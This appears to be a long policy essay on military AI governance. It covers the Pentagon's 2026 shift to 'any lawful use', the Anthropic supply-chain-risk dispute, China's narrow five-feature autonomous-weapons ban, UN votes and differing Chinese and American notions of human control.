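One passage redefines "Responsible AI", which the 2020 principles used to cover judgment, testing and bias. Hegseth's version has two requirements: the models the department buys must be free of "ideological 'tuning'", and their suppliers must not impose usage rules that could limit lawful military applications. He gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services.

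The memo also changes how officials should weigh risk. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test them for a particular mission. He listed test and evaluation among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers", and created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

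Hegseth's argument has some force, because soldiers may die if an enemy fields a working system two years earlier while their own side is delayed by paperwork. But the argument holds only if a system that skips a test works about as well as one that passes it. Skipping the test would get the summer-trained drone to the valley sooner, but wouldn't stop it from attacking the tractors.

The memo doesn't repeal the 2020 principles. It directs the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which had absorbed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2022, to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy. The Department of Defense's original announcement, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, is still on its website under a banner marking it as historical. The banner is weak evidence that the principles have lapsed, since many archived policies are still valid.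 The GAO's survey is better evidence that the guidelines are still in use, because the auditors were still measuring projects against them in October. Czyz also said the department had signalled that staff should implement them.

Parts of the older approach survive in narrower rules. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September makes developers fully accountable for code written with AI and requires a human to approve changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record which models and significant datasets they used. The instruction therefore makes traceability mandatory, although it covers how people write software and not how a weapon picks targets.

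Congress could protect more requirements by writing them into law, because the Barrier Removal Board can't waive statutory requirements. According to INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, both armed services committees put provisions on AI governance frameworks and model assessment into their versions of the 2026 defence bill.

It has also become harder to see who is in charge of the principles. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on President Trump's orders. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts urged the new office to publish the kind of information the CDAO used to supply.

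### The dispute with Anthropic

The demand for unrestricted use led to a conflict with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models. According to the company's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 on access to Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

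Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's most advanced AI systems aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. He accepted that the military must make operational decisions. His objection therefore rests largely on the state of the technology and would weaken if the models became reliable.

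Talks collapsed in late February 2026, and Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a term the government had traditionally applied to foreign adversaries. The label bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Hegseth acted under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts:

- In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic. She called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*.
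- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. The majority held that the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The majority of the appeals judges thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block tasks the department considered authorised. A commander has good reason to worry about software that might refuse halfway through an operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the statute doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Unlike a saboteur, a supplier that announces its limits before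 signing gives the buyer a chance to go elsewhere.

The department told MeriTalk that it had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to agree to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

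Neither court had to decide whether a language model should choose whom to kill. The Pentagon's demand makes the law the only limit on what the department may do with a model. The 2020 principles were meant to add to what the law requires, and Hegseth has openly scorned legal caution, promising "maximum lethality, not tepid legality" in September 2025. The demand doesn't prove that the Pentagon planned to put Claude in an autonomous weapon, since a buyer may refuse a restriction simply to keep its options open.

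The two bans also left much military use untouched. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites press reports that American forces used Claude to assess intelligence and plan strikes on Iran hours after the Pentagon blacklisted the company. OpenAI, which signed a replacement deal the same day, limits the Pentagon to models running in the cloud. Its national security chief argued that this keeps the models out of weapons, because weapons need to compute on board. That is true of a drone without a radio link, but one with a good connection could act on an answer from a distant server.

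Jiang (2026), an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, took a position close to Amodei's in *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. He said that large language models aren't yet predictable, stable or secure enough for lethal autonomous weapons, and warned that the American push could set off an arms race. Jiang is a civilian scholar criticising a rival government, but his technical reasons would apply equally to a Chinese model in a Chinese weapon.

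### The REAIM summits

China and the United States have both moved away from shared declarations at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Both endorsed a joint call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, the United States was among more than 60 countries that backed a Blueprint for Action, but China did not back it. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, Pathways to Action, and neither China nor the United States signed.

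China's official account of the third summit, translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, doesn't explain why China declined to join. The head of its delegation, Li Chijiang, repeated that weapons must always remain under human control and that states should give up their "obsession with absolute military advantage". The United States doesn't appear to have published a reason either. Its refusal is consistent with the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the administration complains that too many international efforts promote "burdensome" regulation, but the plan predates the declaration and shows only the administration's general attitude.

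The most detailed explanation comes from Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the city's Party committee. It is not a Foreign Ministry statement. According to Jin, the United States wants to keep its lead, avoid writing rules with China and preserve its freedom to use autonomous weapons. Jin writes that China found terms such as "responsible use" too vague and feared that the declaration would lock in Western dominance. Jin adds that China is catching up quickly and needs "strategic space" to develop and deploy military AI.

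The complaint about vagueness is the weakest of these. China's own papers call for a "prudent and responsible" approach without defining it, and China endorsed a declaration on responsible use in 2023. The fear of Western dominance fits China's long-standing position much better. But Jin attributes the same motive to Washington as to China, which is to keep room to develop weapons. It sounds better in China's case only because Jin describes the United States as defending a lead and China as closing a gap.

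The declaration's content doesn't obviously explain China's refusal to sign. Hiebert writes that the declaration drew on an expert commission's report, which recommended compliance with international law and human responsibility from design to use. China says it supports both. A government can agree with the whole text and still refuse to sign if it thinks its rival won't comply, a worry Jin also mentions. But the declaration wasn't binding, so signing would have carried little risk for either country beyond awkward questions later.

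### Whether the West still has one position

Most of the Western texts still agree with one another. NATO restates the six principles in its revised strategy and applies them to autonomous systems that use AI. The United States, a NATO member, hasn't publicly disowned them. But the American government now puts speed and unrestricted use first, and it has stopped supporting the summits where its allies try to extend the principles to other countries. "Western principles" is therefore still a fair name for these texts, though Western governments no longer have a common policy.

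Even shared terms are coming to mean different things. In the 2020 principles and in NATO's, bias means an unintended error in how a system treats people or things, such as software that identifies men in traditional dress as fighters. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* describes contract language for "unbiased AI" that the Pentagon issued in October 2026. It requires language models to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, but a model could meet both requirements and still mistake a farmer for a gunman. Contractors have 15 business days to answer a complaint about an output.

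Allies will notice the difference when they share systems. If the Barrier Removal Board waives a test on an American targeting program, a British headquarters that receives the program's target lists still has to satisfy JSP 936. It would have to run the test itself, accept American assurances or do without the lists.

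## Which autonomous weapons China says should be banned

China supports a treaty against autonomous weapons in principle, but the ban it proposed to the CCW in 2022 would apply only to weapons that are lethal, operate with no human control, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and learn to do things that nobody expected. A weapon would need all five features to be banned, and probably no army has or wants such a weapon. China's standards for acceptable autonomous weapons are much more demanding than the ban, but China would let each country decide how to apply them.

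### The five features

Chinese diplomats first gave the list in April 2018, in a paper for the CCW's group of government experts. They repeated it, with small changes of wording, in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). In the 2022 version, the features are:

- *Lethality.* The weapon has "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means". An unarmed reconnaissance drone doesn't count, however well it flies itself.
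- *Autonomy.* No human intervenes or has control at any point in "the entire process" of carrying out a task.
- *Impossibility for termination.* Once the weapon has started, "there is no way to terminate the operation".
- *Indiscriminate killing.* The weapon kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- *Evolution.* The weapon learns from its environment and expands its abilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

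The list has a different purpose in each paper. *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania, 2020) quotes the 2018 list as China's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Under that definition, a munition that its operator could recall wouldn't have been an autonomous weapon. In the 2022 paper, the list covers only the unacceptable weapons, and China adds that this leaves the wider definition open. A recallable munition is then an autonomous weapon that governments should regulate.

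An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must always be under human control. People must be able to suspend it at any time and to use it in a "secure, credible, reliable and manageable manner". It must also comply with the law of war, including the duty to take precautions to spare civilians.

### Whether a weapon must have all five

In paragraph 12, China writes that weapons "with all of the five characteristics" carry significant humanitarian risks, and that countries could work towards a legal instrument "to prohibit such weapons systems". This wording fairly clearly means that the ban would not cover a weapon with only four of the characteristics. An online forum post, *China's position on autonomous weapons*, reads the 2018 list the same way, calling the five features "essential" and the definition "somewhat narrow".

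But China never says that a weapon with only four of the features is acceptable. Paragraph 11 introduces the list with the words "include but not limited to". This could mean that a weapon might be unacceptable for a reason that isn't on the list, in which case China objects to more weapons than it proposes to ban. It could also mean that negotiators might add a sixth condition, which would make the ban narrower. Nothing else in the paper shows which China meant.

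If each feature is either present or absent, a lethal weapon can combine the other four in 16 ways. China proposes to ban one of these combinations. At most two fit its description of an acceptable weapon, which must be under control, stoppable and discriminate, whether or not it learns. The other 13 are neither clearly banned nor clearly acceptable. Some of them may never exist, but others are quite ordinary, as the cases below show.

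China wants only two categories, so these weapons must fall into one or the other. A government that wanted to keep such a weapon would argue that whatever the treaty doesn't ban is acceptable. Its critics could reply that a weapon nobody can stop fails China's own test of acceptability. Paragraph 13, which describes acceptable weapons, better supports the critics, but paragraph 12, which proposes a treaty, better supports the government.

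The word "entire" narrows the autonomy feature further. If a task begins when an officer chooses the target area, almost no weapon has this feature, because someone always gives the order. If the task begins at launch, many existing munitions could have it. China recognises part of the problem and encourages "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution".

The indiscriminate killing feature is the main reason the ban would add little, because the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks. Kania points out that a weapon fitting this description would violate that rule by its nature. A new treaty wouldn't make any lawful attack unlawful, but it could still be useful if it also stopped countries from building or selling the weapon.

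### Four test cases

The effect of the definition is easier to see with particular weapons:

1. A crew launches a loitering munition to hunt air defence radars. The operator can call it back until it begins its dive.
2. Ten minutes into the flight, the enemy jams the radio link and the munition goes on searching alone.
3. A commander draws a box on a map, four kilometres on each side, and sends 40 drones to destroy any armoured vehicle inside it. The drones keep radio silence, so nobody can recall them during the two-hour mission.
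4. A gun on the perimeter of an airbase fires at drones and intruders. Its software retrains itself every night on what its cameras saw, and a guard can cut the power.

For comparison, the International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts all others, according to the Turkish broadcaster A News. The last column of the table applies that position to the four cases, but the Red Cross itself has not ruled on them.

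| Weapon | Chinese features present | Banned under China's proposal? | Acceptable to China? | Red Cross position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recallable munition | Lethality | No | Yes, if it identifies radars reliably | Restrict |
| Jammed munition | Lethality; arguably autonomy and no termination | No | No, because nobody can suspend it | Restrict, or prohibit if unpredictable |
| Silent swarm | Lethality, no termination; autonomy if the task starts at launch | No | No, because nobody can suspend it | Restrict, or prohibit if unpredictable |
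| Learning gun | Lethality; possibly evolution | No | Only if it stays reliable | Prohibit, because it targets people |

None of the four comes close to being banned under China's proposal. Even the silent swarm, which its commander has deliberately made impossible to recall, has a target description and doesn't learn. If the box contained a village and the software sometimes mistook tractors for armoured vehicles, the swarm might kill many farmers, and the attack might well be illegal. But the drones would still be looking for particular targets, so they wouldn't be killing "regardless of" targets as China's list means it.

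The jammed munition is the hardest case for China's distinction. Its operator had control for the first ten minutes, so on a literal reading human control wasn't absent during the "entire process". The operator could also terminate the operation until the enemy jammed the munition. If the ban's criteria apply to a weapon's design, a recall button is enough to keep the munition outside the ban, even if the button rarely works in battle. But an acceptable weapon must be one that people can suspend "at any time", so the enemy's jamming has moved the munition out of the acceptable category.

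Engineers can reduce the problem by programming the munition to fly home or crash in an empty field when it loses contact. It would then stop, though no human would have suspended it. But an enemy could defeat every munition programmed this way by jamming it. China writes that the main purpose of autonomy is to reduce dependence on human and external resources and to help weapons survive on the battlefield. An army that wants autonomy for this reason will be reluctant to buy a munition that stops its attack when its link fails.

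China and the Red Cross would treat the learning gun very differently. China counts learning as evolution only when the results exceed human expectations, so a gun that gradually improves at recognising small drones wouldn't qualify. A gun that began to treat farmers with long tools as intruders might qualify, but the guard's switch would still keep it outside the ban. The Red Cross would prohibit the gun from the start because it fires at people, and perhaps also because its behaviour changes. China asks the experts to distinguish weapons that attack equipment from weapons that attack people, but it proposes no rule based on the distinction.

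The switch would still help, because the guard could stop the gun after its first mistake, whereas nobody could stop the swarm. But the gun would already have shot someone by then, and the Red Cross's approach is meant to prevent the first death as well.

The CCW experts' text has the same two-part structure as China's paper. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes the experts' final report as setting out "elements for an instrument", from which states could negotiate a protocol that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others. The drafts that the experts discussed in 2025 would have prohibited weapons that can't be used in accordance with the law of war, and required human judgement and control over the rest, suited to the context. Under these drafts, none of the four weapons would be banned automatically, and the learning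 gun would be treated less strictly than under the Red Cross's position. But a weapon that can't distinguish civilians would be prohibited even if people could stop it and it couldn't learn, whereas China's list covers only weapons with all of these faults.

### The charge of strategic ambiguity

Kania argued in Lawfare in 2018 that China was being strategically ambiguous about autonomous weapons. CNAS (2018), an American think tank, reported that in the same month as the five-feature paper, the Chinese delegation in Geneva announced its "desire to negotiate and conclude" a protocol against the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The delegation stressed that the ban would be "limited to use only". Stop Killer Robots (2018), the international campaign for a treaty, listed China among 26 states that supported a ban.

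Kania objects that the definition in the Chinese position excludes the weapons that most militaries, including the PLA, are developing, and that no military seems interested in a weapon it could never switch off. The four cases support her. The first three resemble weapons that armies have good reasons to want, and the ban would not apply to any of them.

She is also right that the 2018 proposal did not restrict development. Under a ban on use alone, a country could design, build, stockpile and export the weapon. Such a ban is also hard to maintain in wartime, when both sides have stocks ready and either can claim that the other fired first. The 2022 paper goes somewhat further, using as its model the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which forbids countries from using or transferring lasers designed to blind people permanently. But that protocol does not expressly ban developing or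 producing the lasers, and China asks only for "self-restraint" in research and development.

China's position may have widened since then. In May 2026, at the Shangri-La Dialogue, a security conference in Singapore, the head of the Chinese delegation, Meng Xiangqing, said that China opposes both developing and using lethal intelligent weapons that lack human control, according to Global Times' *China opposes devt and use of lethal intelligent weapons*. Taken literally, this would cover the silent swarm and even research on it. But Meng said this in an answer at the conference, not in a paper filed with the CCW.

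It is harder to show that China kept its proposal narrow in order to deceive. On the day its delegation called for a ban, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. CNAS takes the timing as a sign that China's diplomacy is unlikely to stop it from building such weapons. The timing is good evidence of that, but not of deception, because the delegation had said openly that it wanted to restrict only use. The air force and the Foreign Ministry also may not have known each other's timetable.

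Kania offers a second explanation, that China practises "legal warfare" by using the law to constrain its rivals while avoiding constraints on itself. This fits the five features poorly, because a ban that covers no weapon would constrain the United States as little as China. China could still improve its reputation by presenting itself as a supporter of a ban that Washington opposes. Ellis's findings on how China speaks to foreign audiences support this milder charge.

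"Ambiguity" is also a slightly odd name for the problem, because a list of five conditions that must all be met is quite precise. The list is too narrow. China is ambiguous about the weapons in between, which it neither proposes to ban nor clearly accepts.

### Two replies

Defenders of China's position can argue that other countries might accept a narrow ban as a minimum. The CCW works by consensus, so one government can block any broader treaty. China argues that general prohibitions could weaken countries' legitimate defences and even their right to peaceful technology. It is also easier to ban a weapon before armies depend on it, and armies that see no use today for a weapon that learns on the battlefield may want one in ten years.

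This reply would be much stronger if China had proposed binding rules for everything above the minimum. China proposed regulating acceptable weapons, but it wants countries to choose "their own specific measures and implementation mechanism", based on their national situation. A country could therefore field the silent swarm, declare its own procedures sufficient, and break no international rule that China has suggested. A narrow ban could also do harm, because a government could cite it as proof that any weapon outside it was legitimate.

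The other reply is that countries have never agreed on what an autonomous weapon is, which is true. According to the United Nations record, the CCW's experts had four broad approaches to the question before them when they met in April 2018. China calls the definition the key to any practical control. That view has some merit, because without an agreed definition the same treaty could outlaw a ship's defensive gun in one country and permit the silent swarm in another.

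But the lack of agreement doesn't explain why China chose such a narrow definition, since broader ones were available. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, a weapon counts as autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once activated. The PLA's official dictionary of 2011 similarly defines an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to "pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets automatically", in Kania's translation. All four test cases could fit that description. A dictionary and a treaty proposal have different purposes, and a state has good reason not to ban everything its dictionary defines. Still, Chinese diplomats could have defined the weapons they were discussing without requiring that they be impossible to stop and able to evolve by themselves.

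The American definition covers many more weapons than China's, but the directive sets rules for approving them and doesn't ban them. This leaves armies with about as much freedom as China's narrow definition, under which a ban would cover almost no weapons. Inspectors would also struggle to enforce either approach because, as Kania notes, nobody can tell from a drone's appearance how autonomous it is.

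### China's position on a binding treaty

China has supported a treaty for longer than its critics sometimes suggest, but with more conditions. According to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016), China supported a legally binding protocol that year. Lawfare observes that China's April 2018 paper did not express this support, though the delegation called for a protocol a few days later. Kania reports that in October 2019 China told the General Assembly that a binding instrument on fully autonomous lethal weapons was "necessary" to prevent "automated killing by machines".

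By October 2025 China had come to treat the need for a binding instrument as conditional. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), China supports negotiating one "when the conditions are mature" and says countries "should seek consensus" first on the characteristics of the weapons and the scope of regulation. The Chinese text, *中国代表团在第80届联大一委关于常规武器的专题发言*, is firmer, with all parties first reaching agreement on these matters.

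China wants governments to agree on a definition of autonomous weapons before they negotiate rules, so a single government could hold up the whole negotiation by disputing the definition. Negotiators usually settle the two together, because a government can accept a broad definition if the rules are light, or strict rules if the definition is narrow. China may sincerely believe that clear terms should come first, but a state that wanted no treaty could make the same demand.

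A month later, China's *Working paper* (2025) for the CCW called the convention the most appropriate forum for the subject and expressed hope for "substantive progress as soon as possible". It did not mention a binding instrument. China probably hadn't dropped its support for one, since most of the paper is about other conventional weapons, and Meng repeated in May 2026 that China supports a binding instrument when conditions are mature. Neither he nor the diplomats have said how to tell when conditions are mature.

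### How China and the United States voted

The UN General Assembly can't make binding arms control law, but its votes show which countries are willing to oppose it publicly. In November 2023 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. China abstained, according to the United Nations. The resolution only stressed the urgency of the problem and asked the Secretary-General for a report.

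Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) reports that the Assembly adopted another resolution in December 2024, by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions, and created a new forum for discussion. The totals don't show how China voted.

China abstained again on 1 December 2025, when the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The resolution only called on CCW members to work towards completing the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) criticised the resolution for not launching negotiations, although 42 states had said in September that they were ready to begin on the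 basis of the experts' draft. China's insistence on agreeing the definition first would explain an abstention, but its October statement came before the vote and doesn't mention the resolution.

On the same day, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI, with five states voting against and five abstaining. China did neither, so its caution that day applied only to autonomous weapons.

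In October 2026, 163 states in the First Committee backed a resolution that called for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026). China was not among the opponents, but it may have abstained rather than voted in favour.

The United States has resisted these resolutions more openly than China. It neither opposed nor abstained in 2023, but it voted against the resolutions of 2025 and 2026. Criticism of China for avoiding binding rules therefore applies at least as much to the United States. However, the American votes don't justify China's five features, because they have no bearing on how many weapons the Chinese ban would cover. The United States can be asked to defend its refusal of a treaty, while China, which says it wants one, can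 be asked which weapons it would give up.

Abstaining is also an easy way for China to keep both options open. These resolutions pass by huge margins, and China didn't need to vote against them to avoid being bound. In the CCW, by contrast, every member has a veto. Countries could instead write a treaty elsewhere, as they did with anti-personnel landmines in 1997, but the states with the most advanced weapons could refuse to join.

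### The 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 for their five-yearly Review Conference. Campaigners wanted them to adopt a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) had urged states to use the experts' text as a starting point and only strengthen it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had originally asked for a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

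The conference agreed on less, giving a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, A News reports. The instrument could become a protocol that binds the states that join it or a non-binding political document. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one.

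CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other big arms producers watered down the agreement. (This CNA is a Singapore broadcaster, not the American research organisation.) The conference decides by consensus, so China must at least have let the outcome pass. China could do so easily because the mandate does not commit it to a binding treaty or settle the definition.

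The experts will now have to decide which weapons the instrument should prohibit. If China insists that a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban may cover only weapons that no army has. But other governments could use the 2022 paper to bargain, by proposing that its description of an acceptable weapon become a binding rule. Nobody could then use an autonomous weapon that people can't suspend at any time. China would have to accept a treaty that prohibits the silent swarm or explain why its own condition shouldn't be law.

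## What human control means in Chinese and Western texts

Chinese and American officials both promise that people will control weapons, or at least exercise judgment over them, but they rarely explain which decisions people will make. Control can mean that a soldier approves every shot or, more loosely, that a president orders a war and never sees a list of targets. A government can therefore keep its promise with much less human involvement than its audience expects.

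### Four kinds of control

Suppose an army sends 20 armed drones to stop a column of enemy supply lorries. People could control the attack in four ways:

- *Approving each shot.* An operator looks at every lorry the drones find and decides whether to attack it.
- *Supervising with power to stop.* The drones attack by themselves while an officer watches and can call them off.
- *Setting limits before launch.* A commander chooses the road, the type of target and the time at which the drones must give up. After that nobody intervenes.
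- *Deciding to go to war.* The country's leaders decide whether to fight, and leave the rest to the armed forces and their machines.

If a coach full of refugees joins the column, an operator who approves each shot has a good chance of noticing it, while a supervisor has to spot it among 20 video feeds before a drone attacks. The commander's limits will protect the passengers only if the commander thought of coaches beforehand, and the decision to go to war won't protect them at all. But a commander who bars the drones from the road during an evacuation may save more people than an operator who approves targets in a hurry.

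A contributor to War on the Rocks argues that the term "loop" falsely implies continuous human oversight, which even existing conventional weapons don't have. He prefers to emphasise the judgment of the people who authorise force before a weapon is deployed. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, but the gunner chooses where it will land. The commander of the drones chooses only a description of what to attack, so the commander's limits on the drones have to prevent mistakes that the gunner could prevent by aiming.

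### The American standard

The main American text is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems*, better known as Directive 3000.09. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require anyone to approve each shot or watch the weapon after launch. A commander who sets sensible limits and then loses contact with the drones could have exercised an appropriate level of judgment.

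The word "appropriate" is useful because it lets the standard vary with the situation. A ship's crew may have a few seconds to stop an incoming missile, while the planners of a bombing raid may have days, so a single rule would be too strict for the crew or too lax for the planners. The disadvantage is that the Pentagon itself decides what is appropriate.

The U.S. Department of Defense requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The department also requires a weapon to have performed reliably under realistic conditions, and the people who use it to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Its directive doesn't cover cyber capabilities or mines, and mines have killed without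 an operator for well over a century.

The current version of the directive dates from January 2023 and may soon change. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to be public.

Some senators want to protect the present standard. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democrat, wrote to Secretary Hegseth that he worried about any revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft of the 2027 defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Congress passed that language, the Pentagon couldn't drop the requirement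 by rewriting its own directive, but it would still have to decide how much judgment was appropriate.

### What Jiang and Meng promised

Chinese officials use stronger words. Xinhua reports that Defence Ministry spokesman Jiang Bin, in his March 2026 reply to a reporter, called for "human primacy" in military AI. The Chinese phrase, *you ren zhudao*, means roughly that people take the lead. A commander can take the lead in an operation while delegating most of its decisions, so the phrase fits any of the four kinds of control.

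Jiang also objected to "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death". Taken literally, this objection would require a person to approve each attack that might kill someone. It would rule out supervised drones that attack on their own, because an algorithm would choose who dies unless the supervisor stepped in. It would also rule out many of the weapons China called acceptable in its 2022 paper. Jiang probably didn't mean to withdraw that paper, which states China's position more carefully.

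Jiang's third objection was to "allowing AI to excessively affect war decisions". This covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, and it could apply to leaders deciding whether to fight. "Excessively" implies some influence is acceptable, but Jiang didn't say how much.

At the Shangri-La Dialogue two months later, Meng Xiangqing said that the final decision-making authority over weapon systems must remain in human hands, according to Global Times. If "final" means the last decision before a weapon fires, a person must approve each shot. But it could also mean the highest authority, which an officer supervising drones has if he can call them off, even if he never does. Meng also said that people must keep control of war itself, a commitment that applies to leaders and would allow a great deal of automation below them.

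China's official texts most clearly support human supervision with the power to stop the system. The 2022 paper requires it, and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes an earlier Chinese statement on AI in general, that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The American directive has no equally firm requirement that people always be able to stop a weapon. However, the Pentagon has named the officials who must apply its weaker standard, whereas China published its stronger one without saying who in the PLA must apply it.

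### The same words in two glossaries

The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua produced two lists of definitions, which show how easily negotiators could misunderstand one another. Neither list is official, but the Chinese group included two professors from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels, so its list reflects more than civilian opinion.

| Term | American list | Chinese list |
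|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Informed decisions, enough information to judge legality, tested weapons and trained operators | Human confirmation at critical points, including before a strike |
| Checking a target | "Target validation": a review during the mission that includes the law of war | "Target confirmation": a check by the AI system that includes the law of war |
| Controllability | Ability to understand, regulate and manage the system's decisions and output | Human judgment from research to use, with power to suspend or terminate |
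| Loss of control | People can't direct or oversee the system | The system doesn't pursue human aims, or people can't oversee it and intervene |

Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* says that "meaningful human control" has become a focus of international discussions about autonomous weapons, driverless cars and medical AI. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the English version of the Chinese list, notes that scholars coined the phrase and that it is "not an official military term". The working group understands it to mean that people confirm the weapon's work at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and before it strikes, so that the attack doesn't depend only on sensors or software.

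The definition in Brookings (2024) depends more on what the operator knows. An operator who clicks "yes" before every strike without understanding what the screen shows might satisfy the Chinese definition but not the American one. A well-informed commander might satisfy the American definition by making one decision at launch, but the Chinese group would want someone to confirm again before the strike. If a treaty required "meaningful human control" without defining it, each side could become convinced that the other was cheating.

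The Chinese list also uses "confirmation" in two senses that a foreign reader could easily confuse. In the entry on meaningful human control, people do the confirming. But under "target confirmation", the AI system itself verifies the target and checks that it is legitimate under the laws of war. A Chinese officer could therefore truthfully say that every target had been confirmed even if no person had looked at any of them.

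Another Chinese entry, "operation authorization", resembles setting limits before launch. People authorise the system to make decisions within a defined scope and supervise it, but they don't have to approve each strike. The group seems to regard authorisation as an ordinary part of using AI and confirmation before a strike as part of a scholarly ideal, so its definition of meaningful human control is poor evidence of how the PLA would fight.

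Chinese and American texts also use different terms for the ability to switch a system off. Tsinghua CISS includes the power to suspend or terminate a system's operation in its definition of controllability. Brookings puts this power under "governability" instead, the Pentagon's term for being able to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. If an American delegate promised a "controllable" weapon, a Chinese delegate would probably take that to include an off switch, though the American might not have meant to promise one.

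The American list also separates command from control. Command is the authority to tell someone what to do, while control is the act of telling them, which depends on communication. A commander who loses contact with drones still has command but has lost control in this sense. The word "judgment" suits the Pentagon partly because a commander can exercise it before launch and needs no radio link afterwards. This matters to a military that, as War on the Rocks notes, is preparing to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

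Chinese and American definitions of losing control also differ. Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, wrote the Chinese entry in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). Suppose a software fault sends a drone towards the wrong village, but its operator can still call it back. Li's definition counts this as a loss of control because the drone isn't doing what people intended, while the American definition doesn't because the operator can still direct it. If the two governments agreed to report losses of control to each other, China would have promised to report many more faults than the United States.

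Li also suggests borrowing two tests from international law for deciding when a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it equips or finances the group and organises or plans its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular act. If the tests are applied to an AI system instead of an armed group, a commander who sets limits before launch has something like overall control, and an operator who approves each shot has effective control.

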